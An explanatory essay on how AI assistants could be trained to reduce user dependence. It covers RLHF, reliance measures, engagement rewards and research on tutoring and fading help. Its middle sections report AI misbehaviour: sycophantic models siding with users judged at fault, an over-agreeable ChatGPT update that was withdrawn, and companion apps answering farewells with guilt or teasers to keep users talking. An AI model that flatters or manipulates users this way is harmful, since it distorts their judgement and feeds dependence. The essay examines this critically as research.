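# Training AI assistants to reduce how much their users need them

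## What would it mean for an assistant to make itself less needed?

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini largely on judgements of whether individual answers are correct, safe and liked by people. Some researchers want to add the longer-term aim of helping users become more capable and better connected to other people, so that they need the assistant less. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, urge developers to care about what people can do without AI as well as with it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call for at least one opt-in mode that serves users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next reply. Teachers and psychotherapists have long had versions of this idea. Teachers call temporary help "scaffolding", and psychotherapists call the planned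 ending of treatment "termination".

### Three users

The logs of three hypothetical users' visits to an assistant would look almost the same, though the users want different kinds of help. A student pastes in her algebra homework every evening and asks for the answers. A man asks every night whether his partner still loves him, and copies in the day's messages as evidence. An accountant has the assistant write short scripts that merge spreadsheets, and doesn't want to learn programming.

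The student relies on the assistant for a skill her school expects her to acquire. The accountant is delegating, since she wants the merged spreadsheet and isn't trying to learn how to make it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives a nearly identical example. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if the person has said they want to improve. Anderson and colleagues would let users decide by choosing a role for the assistant: a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, or a coach that challenges them.

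The man relies on the assistant for emotional support, as some real people do. *Reassurance Robots* (2026), a study of online posts by people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), found more than 25 posts about compulsions that involved AI, many of them requests for reassurance. Some posters recognised what they were doing and asked others how to stop. They are a small, self-selected group, and a man who worries about his relationship does not necessarily have OCD.

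On some nights he also asks whether to send a message he has drafted, or whether to leave. Relying on the assistant for decisions raises a separate problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and describe a group of users who had it write their romantic messages word for word, returning for each new line over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Elsewhere in the data, people sent messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it because the words did not feel like their own. Life choices have no correct answer to check against, as algebra problems do, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this makes undue deference harder to detect and possibly more consequential.

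### Reliance and dependence

Reliance means using an assistant for something, whether or not a person could do it alone. This is not bad in itself. Dependence is reliance that leaves them unable to manage, or distressed, when the assistant is unavailable.

Sharma and colleagues grade this in four steps. On the lowest, the AI is one tool among many and the person functions normally without it. The second step is habitual checking and some discomfort when the AI is unavailable, the third is real difficulty and distress, and the fourth is being unable to get through the day. The scale does not include frequency of use. The accountant could run forty scripts a week and stay on the lowest step, as long as an outage would only slow down an afternoon's work. If the office's month-end accounts came to depend on scripts that nobody there could read, the same habit would suggest greater dependence.

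The literature does not use these words consistently. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), on software engineers, applies "dependence" to any routine use of a helpful tool, which is closer to reliance as defined above. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026), on a questionnaire about language models, defines dependence more sharply. In tasks, it begins when people come to need the model for things they could once do alone, and in relationships, when they favour the model over human company. The student could never do algebra, so under the task definition she cannot have become dependent, even though she has the most to lose.

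Dependence can also be partly a lack of confidence. One respondent in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, reported feeling almost helpless at times without a chatbot, despite knowing that they could learn new things on their own. *The Code That Binds Us*, by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, describes emotional reliance as ranging from something like a child's fondness for a toy to an attachment that the person finds hard or impossible to give up.

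Sharma and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from losing power over one's own life. They see no loss of power in someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. They would worry if the person needed the lost skill to see the world accurately or to act on their own values.

### How training works

Training starts with pretraining, in which a developer adjusts a model on an enormous body of text until it predicts well what comes next. Such a model can continue a document, but it won't dependably answer a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps OpenAI used to turn such a model into an assistant.

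They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing example answers for the model to imitate. The model then produced several answers to the same request, and the contractors ranked them. From those rankings the researchers trained a second model, a preference model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a number. The usual formula turns the difference between two such numbers into a prediction about people:

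P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the student asks for the solution to an equation. Answer A gives the full solution, and answer B gives a hint. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a rater would choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the preference model's scores until predictions like this one fit the choices people made.

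The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, developers also keep the assistant close to its earlier version during this step, so that training for higher scores does not change it without limit. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

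Developers have added a lot to training beyond human comparisons since 2022. Sharma and colleagues mention training data that models generate from written principles, though they still give human feedback a central role. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and says that the choice and weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. Human comparisons are still in use. In its July 2026 documentation for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers.

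The training objective, or reward, is the score that training is designed to raise. Whatever raises the score becomes more common, whether or not anyone intended it. Anything the score doesn't measure may improve, get worse or stay the same, and training will not correct it. A contractor comparing answers A and B can see that A solves the equation, but nobody in the process sees how the student does on Thursday's test. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to human values at large.

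The omission is harder to spot with the man who asks the same question every night, because each answer can be reasonable. Anderson and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals and the assistant replies that the other person is probably just busy. That is sensible comfort the first time, but over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the relationship, and a rating of any single reply won't reflect that delay. Manzini and colleagues argue more generally that choices and ratings are a remote proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what people more deeply need.

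An assistant trained on ratings need not do harm. A clear explanation may both please the rater and teach the student. But when one response would please the rater more and another would teach the student more, training favors the one that pleases the rater.

### Performance with and without the assistant

Suppose the student gets 9 out of 10 problems right with the assistant open, and 5 out of 10 a week later with it switched off. Her unassisted performance is 50%, and the assisted-unassisted gap is 40 percentage points.

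A wide gap can be harmless. The accountant can produce every script with the assistant and none without it, which is the widest gap possible, but she has lost nothing she wanted. The gap can also shrink without the user learning anything. If the assistant became so unreliable that the student got only 6 problems right with its help, her gap would fall from 4 problems to 1, but she would know no more algebra than before. For someone who wants to learn, unassisted performance has to improve.

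It also needs a comparison, since the student might have scored 5 without using the assistant. Liu and colleagues made this comparison in a randomised experiment with fractions. One group worked through 12 problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it would give correct answers on request, and then lost access without warning for the last 3. The other group never had an assistant. The first group solved 57% of those last problems, and the second solved 74%. The first group also skipped more of them, 20% against 11%, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

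Part of that difference may have come from how the researchers screened participants, which could have left weaker people in the AI group. They ran a second, larger experiment with a pretest to address this, and the difference shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the group without AI solving 77%. This smaller difference is the safer estimate. Within the AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this does not prove that asking for hints caused the higher scores, but it fits the view in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) that learning depends on how user and assistant divide the reasoning.

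The sessions lasted about fifteen minutes and the test followed immediately, so the results don't show what a school year of such evenings would do. The man has no test to take, so the closest measure of how he does without the assistant is whether he sleeps and whether he can talk to his partner on an evening when his phone is dead.

### Less use, less help, less need

"Making itself less needed" could refer to three aims. Less use means fewer visits, messages or minutes. Less help means the assistant does less of the work when someone asks, for example by giving a hint instead of an answer. Less need means the person would lose less if the assistant disappeared.

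People can use an assistant less without needing help any less. The student stops opening the assistant in July because school is out, but in September she needs as much help as before. Or the man stops asking the assistant for reassurance and puts the same question to his partner every night instead. He still needs reassurance just as badly, and the assistant would have answered him as fully as ever.

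An assistant can also help less without making itself less needed. The accountant asks for a script and gets a lesson about loops. She rephrases, gets another lesson, and has her script after six messages instead of one. She has used the assistant more and still needs it as much as before.

Less need is the easiest to overlook because it can happen without any visible change. The student may reach 8 out of 10 on her own and still open the assistant every evening to check her work, with full solutions still available on request. The man may still talk to it every night but sleep soundly when he can't. The accountant can come to need the assistant less even as it gives her more help. If it adds plain instructions to each script, a colleague can run and repair the scripts without her having to learn any programming.

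The three affect one another in ways that differ between people. Reassurance is the clearest example of help that can increase need. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* describes a habit that brings only temporary relief and helps to keep the symptoms going. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* explains that reassurance lowers anxiety, and that this relief makes the next request more likely. If the man is caught in that loop, less reassurance might eventually leave him needing less. If he is lonely, or has good reason to doubt his partner, it might only leave him worse off. Giving the accountant less help achieves nothing.

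A reward for less use would therefore favour an assistant that people find tiresome and abandon, and a reward for less help would favour one that withholds help from everyone. Either assistant could score well even if the student learned no algebra. Can training reward reduced need without also rewarding assistants that are merely unused or unhelpful?

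## Why do approval and engagement rewards push towards more reliance?

A developer can reward an assistant for answers that people approve of, or for conversations that keep people using the product. Neither reward measures how well people manage without the assistant, but both can increase reliance if the replies that win approval or bring people back tend to leave them less able or less willing to manage alone.

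### The timing of ratings

The student clicks thumbs-up on Monday evening, as soon as she has the solution to her equation. The developer can train on that click but never sees how she does on Thursday's test.

Even if the school sent the developer her mark, someone would have to work out which of the week's replies had contributed to it, a problem researchers call credit assignment. By Thursday she may have exchanged forty messages with the assistant and sat through three lessons. Anderson and colleagues argue that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the delay grows, so training drifts towards signals that are plentiful and easy to collect, such as ratings of single replies. In their view, commercial measures such as retention add to the pressure because they also favour quick, pleasant exchanges. An assistant can also pass every test that scores one conversation at a time and still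 do harm through small nudges that add up over weeks.

The delay matters much less for the accountant. She runs the script and sees whether it merged the spreadsheets before she rates it, so she already knows nearly everything that matters to her. Anderson and colleagues accept that training on preferences works well when people can judge success immediately.

### Approval and agreement

The man can't check an answer about his partner in this way, and the reply that pleases him most may be the one that takes his side. Agreeing with or praising a user without good grounds is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people. Across 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, the assistants affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test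 used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight turns, with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point (25%) more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than the other group did. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined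 conflicts were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for repair, but the live conversations are closer to ordinary use.

People still preferred the sycophantic model. In the live conversations, they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. A preference model fitted to ratings like these would score agreement more highly. Changing the tone would probably not help much, since warm and machine-like versions of the same reply affected people's judgement similarly. Their judgement also didn't depend on whether they thought a person or an AI had written the reply.

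The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to participants' intention to return, which they stated after a single session. This is evidence of future reliance, but nobody tested whether people later coped worse alone. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so part of the difference may be a reaction to criticism. In the live conversations, nobody could check who had been at fault, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

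OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company had changed several things at once, so the clicks may not fully explain the problem. Anderson and colleagues take such withdrawals as a sign that sycophancy is not a rare accident. Users noticed this version quickly because it was so blatant, and a milder one could have stayed in use much longer.

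### What users rate highly

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks. The conversation might distort the user's beliefs, or the user might hand over to the AI either moral judgements or actions that ought to express their own values. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because they could seldom tell from a transcript whether harm followed. They also graded four conditions that could make harm more likely, including reliance, using the scale described earlier. The larger model's grades were within one level of human graders' more than 95% of the time.

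Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates for the severe grade:

| What the grader looked for | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Moral judgements handed over | 1 in 2,100 |
| Personal actions handed over | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerable user | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

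Severe cases are rare, but rates vary widely by subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up some 40% of use, and also for education and career conversations. But the researchers do not treat a missing skill as disempowerment in itself, so their measure could miss an assistant that did all of the student's homework.

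Conversations that scored high on reliance were often very long. In one cluster, people consulted Claude about medical, legal and family matters for 40 to 300 or more exchanges, asked whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. Most people with moderate or severe reliance still had some human support, but for about a quarter it had collapsed. Disempowerment potential generally rose with reliance.

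To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers graded another sample of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Where there were signs of actual harm, approval fell well below average if users seemed to have acted against their own values, often with expressions of regret, but stayed above average if they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Asking people for a second rating a month later might therefore catch the message that the man wishes he hadn't sent, but it would probably miss a false belief about his partner that he never came to doubt.

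These data cannot show that people approved of the conversations because of the disempowering replies. Users chose whether to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. People might give more thumbs-up whenever they discuss personal matters, although the researchers found the same pattern within each subject area. The researchers also examined each conversation separately rather than following people over time, so they could not tell whether Claude made anyone more reliant or whether people who were already struggling used it more. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, but that could be because different people were rating.

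Most developers also don't train directly on raw clicks, so the researchers tested one of the preference models used between the clicks and the training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to draw out disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. The preference model then picked the reply it scored highest from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering replies among those picked hardly changed as the batches grew, which suggests that the model neither favoured nor disfavoured them strongly.

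On this evidence, that preference model pushed neither towards disempowerment nor away from it, although the users' clicks would have suggested a push towards it. Any tendency towards disempowerment that the assistant already had would therefore have remained after this step of training. The result comes from artificial conversations, and the researchers found that the model they used to grade the replies was sometimes inconsistent.

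Sharma and colleagues suggest that high approval may also reflect a lasting human desire to defer, which they do not treat as harmful in itself. Children defer to parents, and some adults willingly give others authority over parts of their lives. Anthropic also notes that users asked Claude to tell them what to do, and it did, so they were not passive victims of manipulation. If the man thought it over and still wanted the assistant to word his messages, his thumbs-up would accurately reflect what he wants. But he would also give a thumbs-up on a night when he was only anxious, so the rating alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

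### Rewarding continued use

Some developers have rewarded use itself instead of users' opinions. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers collected 50 million partial conversations and labelled each chatbot message by what the user did next. In the simplest version, a message counted as engaging if the user kept talking, and the last message or two before the user left counted as failures. They then trained a second model to predict these labels. Without retraining the chatbot, the app had it draft several replies at each turn, usually four, and sent the one with the highest predicted engagement.

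The team tried three versions on new users for 30 days and compared them with the chatbot alone. Picking replies that kept the conversation going made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention, the number of users still active on day 30, by 12.1%. Picking replies that users were unlikely to replace by pressing the button for a new one made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two made conversations 16.8% longer and raised retention by 30.3%.

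So avoiding bad replies did about twice as much to bring people back as prolonging the conversation did. This favours the more charitable view of engagement, that people return to things they find good. For an entertainment app, whether people find it good may be most of what matters. But the researchers took long conversations as a sign that users were enjoying themselves, and someone who stayed up talking later than they wanted to would produce the same data.

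The labels also count a friendly goodbye as a failure, because the user leaves after it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companion apps do at this moment. GPT-4o played the user in conversations on six apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai, and said goodbye after four exchanges. The apps replied to 37% of 1,200 farewells with a manipulative attempt to keep the user there. Some replies expressed hurt that the user was leaving already, and others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie.

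In controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, these manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, accounted for the extra messages. The replies also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it. A reward that counted messages would therefore have gone up while people were growing annoyed. However, an audit of finished apps cannot show where the behaviour came from. A reward for engagement could have produced it, but so could a developer's written instructions or dialogue in the models' training text.

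### When more use brings less benefit

Even when a developer has good intentions, more use may not mean more benefit to the user. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves the chips or is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

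In one mathematical model, a person using a feed of posts or videos has two selves. The impulsive self takes the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all and, when the impulsive self is quiet, whether to stay. The model counts only the reflective self's benefit as the person's real benefit.

A session has two stretches. In the first, the person is still getting something out of it. Each item is worth v on average, and costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that the person still has more to gain. Once that ends, the person would like to leave, but with probability p the impulsive self carries on to another item, which is worth nothing and still costs W. The averages are:

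Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In the man's nightly conversations, each "item" is one exchange with the assistant. Suppose a useful exchange is worth 2 to him, his time is worth 1, and q starts at 0.8.

| Change to the assistant | p | q | Exchanges per night | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to leave | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
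| Much harder to leave | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to leave as he will put up with | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Useful for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

As the assistant becomes harder to leave, he uses it more and benefits less. Beyond the fourth row his benefit would be negative, and since his reflective self can foresee that, he would stop using it altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, engagement peaks exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero. A developer who tracked only the number of exchanges would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly left.

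The last row shows why heavy use isn't necessarily a bad sign. The man again has ten exchanges a night, but the assistant has useful things to offer for longer, and his benefit has doubled. Someone who only counted exchanges couldn't tell the fourth and fifth rows apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyze a case in which more tempting content is also more valuable, so benefit can rise with engagement before it starts to fall.

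The model fits an assistant imperfectly. A feed supplies the next video unasked, but the man has to type his next question, so an assistant may have less power to keep him going unless it ends each reply with an invitation to continue. The model can explain why someone uses an assistant too much, but it treats W as fixed and leaves out how past use changes a person, which is part of addiction according to the paper that introduced the model. If months of these conversations crowded out the evenings he used to spend with his partner, W would fall, and the formula would count his growing dependence as a greater benefit from the assistant because he had less else to do.

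### Longer horizons

If the problem is that rewards arrive too early, a developer could wait and reward what happens weeks later. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, does something close to this in its recommendations. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) start from an ideal reward, in which each recommendation earns 1 if the user returns and is active within a set period, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to maximise the total over time.

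Return visits are too infrequent and too delayed to train on directly, so the team looked for earlier behaviour that predicts them. They studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days a week for the next two. People who saved images or explored a subject in depth were more likely to make this change, while those who skimmed many subjects were less likely to, after adjusting for how much each person had seen. The team rewarded saving and in-depth exploration, and penalised images that people opened and left almost at once.

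In tests on Pinterest's home page, rewarding deeper sessions raised the number of visits with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by about 0.1%. The gains were small, but Pinterest has since extended the method to search, related images and notifications. The work shows that credit assignment is possible here, because behaviour within one visit can serve as a proxy for an outcome weeks away. Rewarding deeper sessions also improved on counting clicks, because it stopped rewarding some of the shallow browsing that a click count favours.

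The outcome measured at the end of those weeks was still retention. That may be reasonable for a site where people look for ideas, but it would work badly as a reward for the student's assistant. If she learned her algebra by October and stopped opening the assistant, every later week would score 0, whereas every week would score 1 if she kept needing the answers until June. Measuring the outcome later would help her only if the developer measured something other than retention, such as her mark on Thursday's test.

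## What do teachers know about withdrawing help?

A teacher preparing a student for a test has to decide how much to help her and when to stop. Researchers have studied that decision for about fifty years, and their best-known idea is "scaffolding". For *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) watched a tutor help young children build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. They called the tutor's help scaffolding because it let the children do something they could not yet do alone.

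Pea (2004), who had been a doctoral student in Bruner's laboratory, explains in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* that scaffolding stays only until the child can manage without it. A parent who kept helping after that would seem strange. Pea also complains that researchers have since stretched the word to cover almost anything that improves performance.

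*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that distinguish scaffolding from help in general. The tutor adjusts the help to what the learner has just shown (contingency), reduces it over time (fading), and hands over responsibility for the task. *Distributed Cognition as a Lens to Understand the Effects of Scaffolds* treats this handover as the ultimate goal and fading as one way to promote it. A tutor could phase out hints and still fail if the student couldn't solve problems without them.

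### The contingent shift rule

Wood, in *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*, a talk from 2002, gives a rule for adjusting help. When the learner is in trouble, the tutor helps at once, and helps more if that isn't enough. When the learner succeeds with help, the tutor gives less the next time. Researchers call this the contingent shift rule. Wood distinguishes five levels of help, which might look like this if the student were solving 5x − 7 = 2x + 8:

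| Level | What the tutor does | With this equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encourages or warns in general terms | Tells her to have a go |
| 2 | Names something to do or look at | Asks her to check what she did with the x terms |
| 3 | Names it and points to it | Asks the same and points to the 2x |
| 4 | Offers a choice of next steps | Asks whether to add 2x to both sides or subtract it |
| 5 | Takes the next step | Writes 3x − 7 = 8 |

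The tutor starts at level 1, and the student writes 7x − 7 = 8. She has moved the 2x across without changing its sign. The tutor goes up to level 2, but the student checks her work and sees nothing wrong. Pointing to the 2x doesn't help either, so the tutor offers the choice at level 4. The student decides to subtract and gets 3x − 7 = 8.

Since she has succeeded, the tutor gives less help with the next step. A level 2 question about what to do with the 7 is enough, and she gets 3x = 15. The tutor then says nothing while she divides by 3 and finds that x is 5. On the next equation, the tutor starts at a low level of help again, and doesn't need to step in if she handles the x terms correctly.

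Wood thinks of each of these moves as a hypothesis about how much help the learner needs. Wood says tutors seldom follow the rule, though it sounds easy. They often repeat what they have said and add more detail, which makes the explanation harder to understand. They also have to hold back from doing what they have just suggested, which Wood considers one reason teachers of young children are so tired at the end of the day.

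The rule also leaves out timing. Wood once thought deciding when to step in was fairly simple, but came to believe that nobody can say in advance how long a particular learner should struggle. The commercial tutoring programs Wood looked at stepped in after a fixed time or number of attempts. In QUADRATIC, a program Wood and a colleague built to teach algebra mainly to 11- to 13-year-olds, pupils decided when to ask for help and the program determined how much they got.

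John Anderson, a psychologist who pioneered tutoring software, warned that pupils might keep asking for help until a program gave them the answer. Wood expected instead that the pupils who most needed help would not ask for it. In QUADRATIC, pupils with lower scores on an earlier maths test were less likely to ask for help after a mistake. Some made as many as 30 failed attempts in a row. But everyone worked through the same problems, so the work was harder for the weaker pupils, which may explain part of the difference. An assistant that waits for users to ask would have the same trouble with pupils like these, although our student, who asks for every answer, has the habit John Anderson worried about.

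### Fading worked examples

A teacher can also plan the withdrawal in advance. In *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, Renkl, Atkinson and Maier (2000) did this with worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out step by step. The student's equation takes three steps: subtract 2x, add 7, and divide by 3. She would read all three steps in the first example, then do the division herself in the second, the last two steps in the third, and all three in the fourth. This is called backward fading because the written steps are removed starting from the last, whereas forward fading removes them starting from the first.

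They tried backward fading in two ninth-grade classes in Germany, in a lesson on the cost of running electrical devices. One class followed the sequence just described. The other alternated between complete examples and whole problems, with two of each. Pupils in both classes had to work out 6 of the 12 steps themselves, so only the arrangement differed.

Two days later, the class with fading scored 79% on new problems of the same kind, and the other class scored 62%. On problems with a different structure, the scores were 36% and 21%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The study had only 35 pupils, who were not randomly assigned to the classes, and one of the researchers taught both lessons. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 54 psychology students to groups and taught them probability, this time with forward fading. Fading again improved results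 on problems similar to those practised, apparently because the students made fewer errors while learning.

Both groups in each experiment spent part of the lesson solving whole problems alone. The results therefore support withdrawing help gradually rather than suddenly, but they don't show how pupils would have done if they had kept the full solutions throughout, as our student does.

Teachers can fade other kinds of help in the same way. *Fading*, a reference page from the learning research centre LearnLab, gives an example from foreign vocabulary. A learner first sees each word with its meaning and later has to recall the meaning. Teachers can also fade feedback, giving it immediately at first and after a delay later on.

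### Estimating when a student is ready

A fixed sequence removes the next step on schedule, even if the student has just got the last one wrong. Some tutoring software built before language models instead estimated what each student knew. LearnLab's *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?* describes how programs called Cognitive Tutors use a model of the student's knowledge to choose problems, and constantly update that model using Bayesian knowledge tracing.

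For each skill, such as moving an x term across an equation, the program keeps a probability P that the student has mastered it. The standard version also needs the chance s that she slips and gets it wrong although she has mastered it, and the chance g that she guesses right although she hasn't. After each answer the program revises P:

After a right answer: P′ = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

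After a wrong answer: P′ = Ps / [Ps + (1 − P)(1 − g)]

It then allows for the chance t that she has learned the skill from this attempt:

New P = P′ + (1 − P′)t

As an illustration, suppose the program starts the student at 30%, with s at 0.1, g at 0.2 and t at 0.1. Her first answer is right. The first formula gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%, and the allowance for learning raises this to 69%. Her next four answers change the estimate as follows:

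| Answer | Result | Estimated chance of mastery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 69% |
| 2 | Wrong | 30% |
| 3 | Right | 69% |
| 4 | Right | 92% |
| 5 | Right | 98% |

One wrong answer takes her back to where she started, because someone who has mastered the skill would rarely make a mistake. If the program stops showing her this step once the estimate passes 95%, it does so after the fifth answer. Hou and colleagues note that some programs also brought back a worked step when the estimate or the student's record of right answers fell.

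Researchers expected fading based on such estimates to work even better than a fixed sequence, because the program could stop showing worked steps once they had become a hindrance. But the estimate is reliable only if the answers are the student's own. If she copied all five from an AI assistant in another window, with one typing mistake, the program would still put her at 98%.

### Too much help and too little

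A student can finish her homework without learning anything if she gets too much help, or fail to finish it and also learn nothing if she gets too little. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on Cognitive Tutors, called the choice between giving and withholding help the "assistance dilemma". Hou and colleagues report that reviews of the problem recommend always keeping a final hint available so that a learner who is stuck can continue.

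The right amount of help also changes as people learn. Renkl and Atkinson write in *Structuring the Transition From Example Study to Problem Solving* that studying worked examples is very effective early in learning a skill, but solving problems is better later. More generally, help that benefits a novice can hold back someone more advanced, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect.

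The usual explanation is that people can only keep a few things in mind at once. In her first week of algebra, the student has to think about what each symbol means while she searches for the next step, and a complete solution spares her the search. By the tenth week the symbols take little thought, so reading a complete solution mostly takes up time she could have spent solving the equation.

So a developer could not fix the homework problem by training an assistant to always give hints. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had mainly asked for hints later did better than those who had asked for answers, but they were adults working on fractions, which many of them had presumably learned before. A hint about collecting x terms doesn't much help someone who doesn't know what an x term is. When a student pastes in an equation, the assistant often can't tell whether she has just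 started algebra or has been studying it for weeks.

### Tests of the rule

Most of the confidence in the contingent shift rule came from one small experiment. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies*, Wood, Wood and Middleton (1978) tested four ways of teaching 32 young children to build a block pyramid. The tutor showed them what to do, told them, switched between the two, or followed the rule. The eight children whose tutor followed the rule did far better than the others when they later tried the task alone.

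*What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to repeat the experiment directly, more than forty years later. It tested 285 three-year-olds and had an analysis plan registered beforehand. The tutors spent about as long with each child as those in 1978 and followed their instructions about as accurately (69%, against 70%). This time the rule made no difference, and children in all four groups did about equally well when they worked alone.

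In *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, a commentary on the new results, Hendrick points out that three of the four groups performed much as they had in 1978, and only the group taught by the rule differed. The eight children taught by the rule in 1978 had made far more attempts at the task, so they may have been unusually keen. Random assignment can easily produce such an imbalance in groups that small.

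The replication is much stronger than the other experiment, but it tested a narrow question. The children were three years old, and Smit told Hendrick that many of them lost attention, so the rule might still help older learners who can concentrate for longer. The experiment compared ways of helping, and all four groups then worked without help, so it did not test withdrawing help against keeping it. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit concludes that scaffolding works less well than people believed, not that it doesn't work at all.

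Studies in ordinary classrooms have also given mixed results. Hou and colleagues cite one in which highly contingent support improved achievement only when help was infrequent. Thirty Dutch teachers taught five lessons on the European Union to 768 pupils aged 12 to 15, who worked in small groups. The researchers coached 17 of the teachers to check what pupils understood before helping them. The share of the coached teachers' responses that fitted the rule rose from about 50% to 80%. These teachers also left each group alone for roughly ten minutes instead of five, probably because careful help takes more time.

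Overall, pupils did not learn more from teachers who followed the rule more closely. A benefit appeared on a multiple-choice test in groups that worked alone for long stretches, but only after the researchers adjusted for how hard pupils said they had tried. In groups the teacher visited often, pupils did better with less contingent help. A second test of knowledge showed neither pattern. Because the benefit depended on so many conditions, it is weak evidence for the rule.

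However, pupils appreciated contingent help slightly more. An assistant that adjusts its help may therefore not always get lower ratings, though ratings cannot measure whether the help worked.

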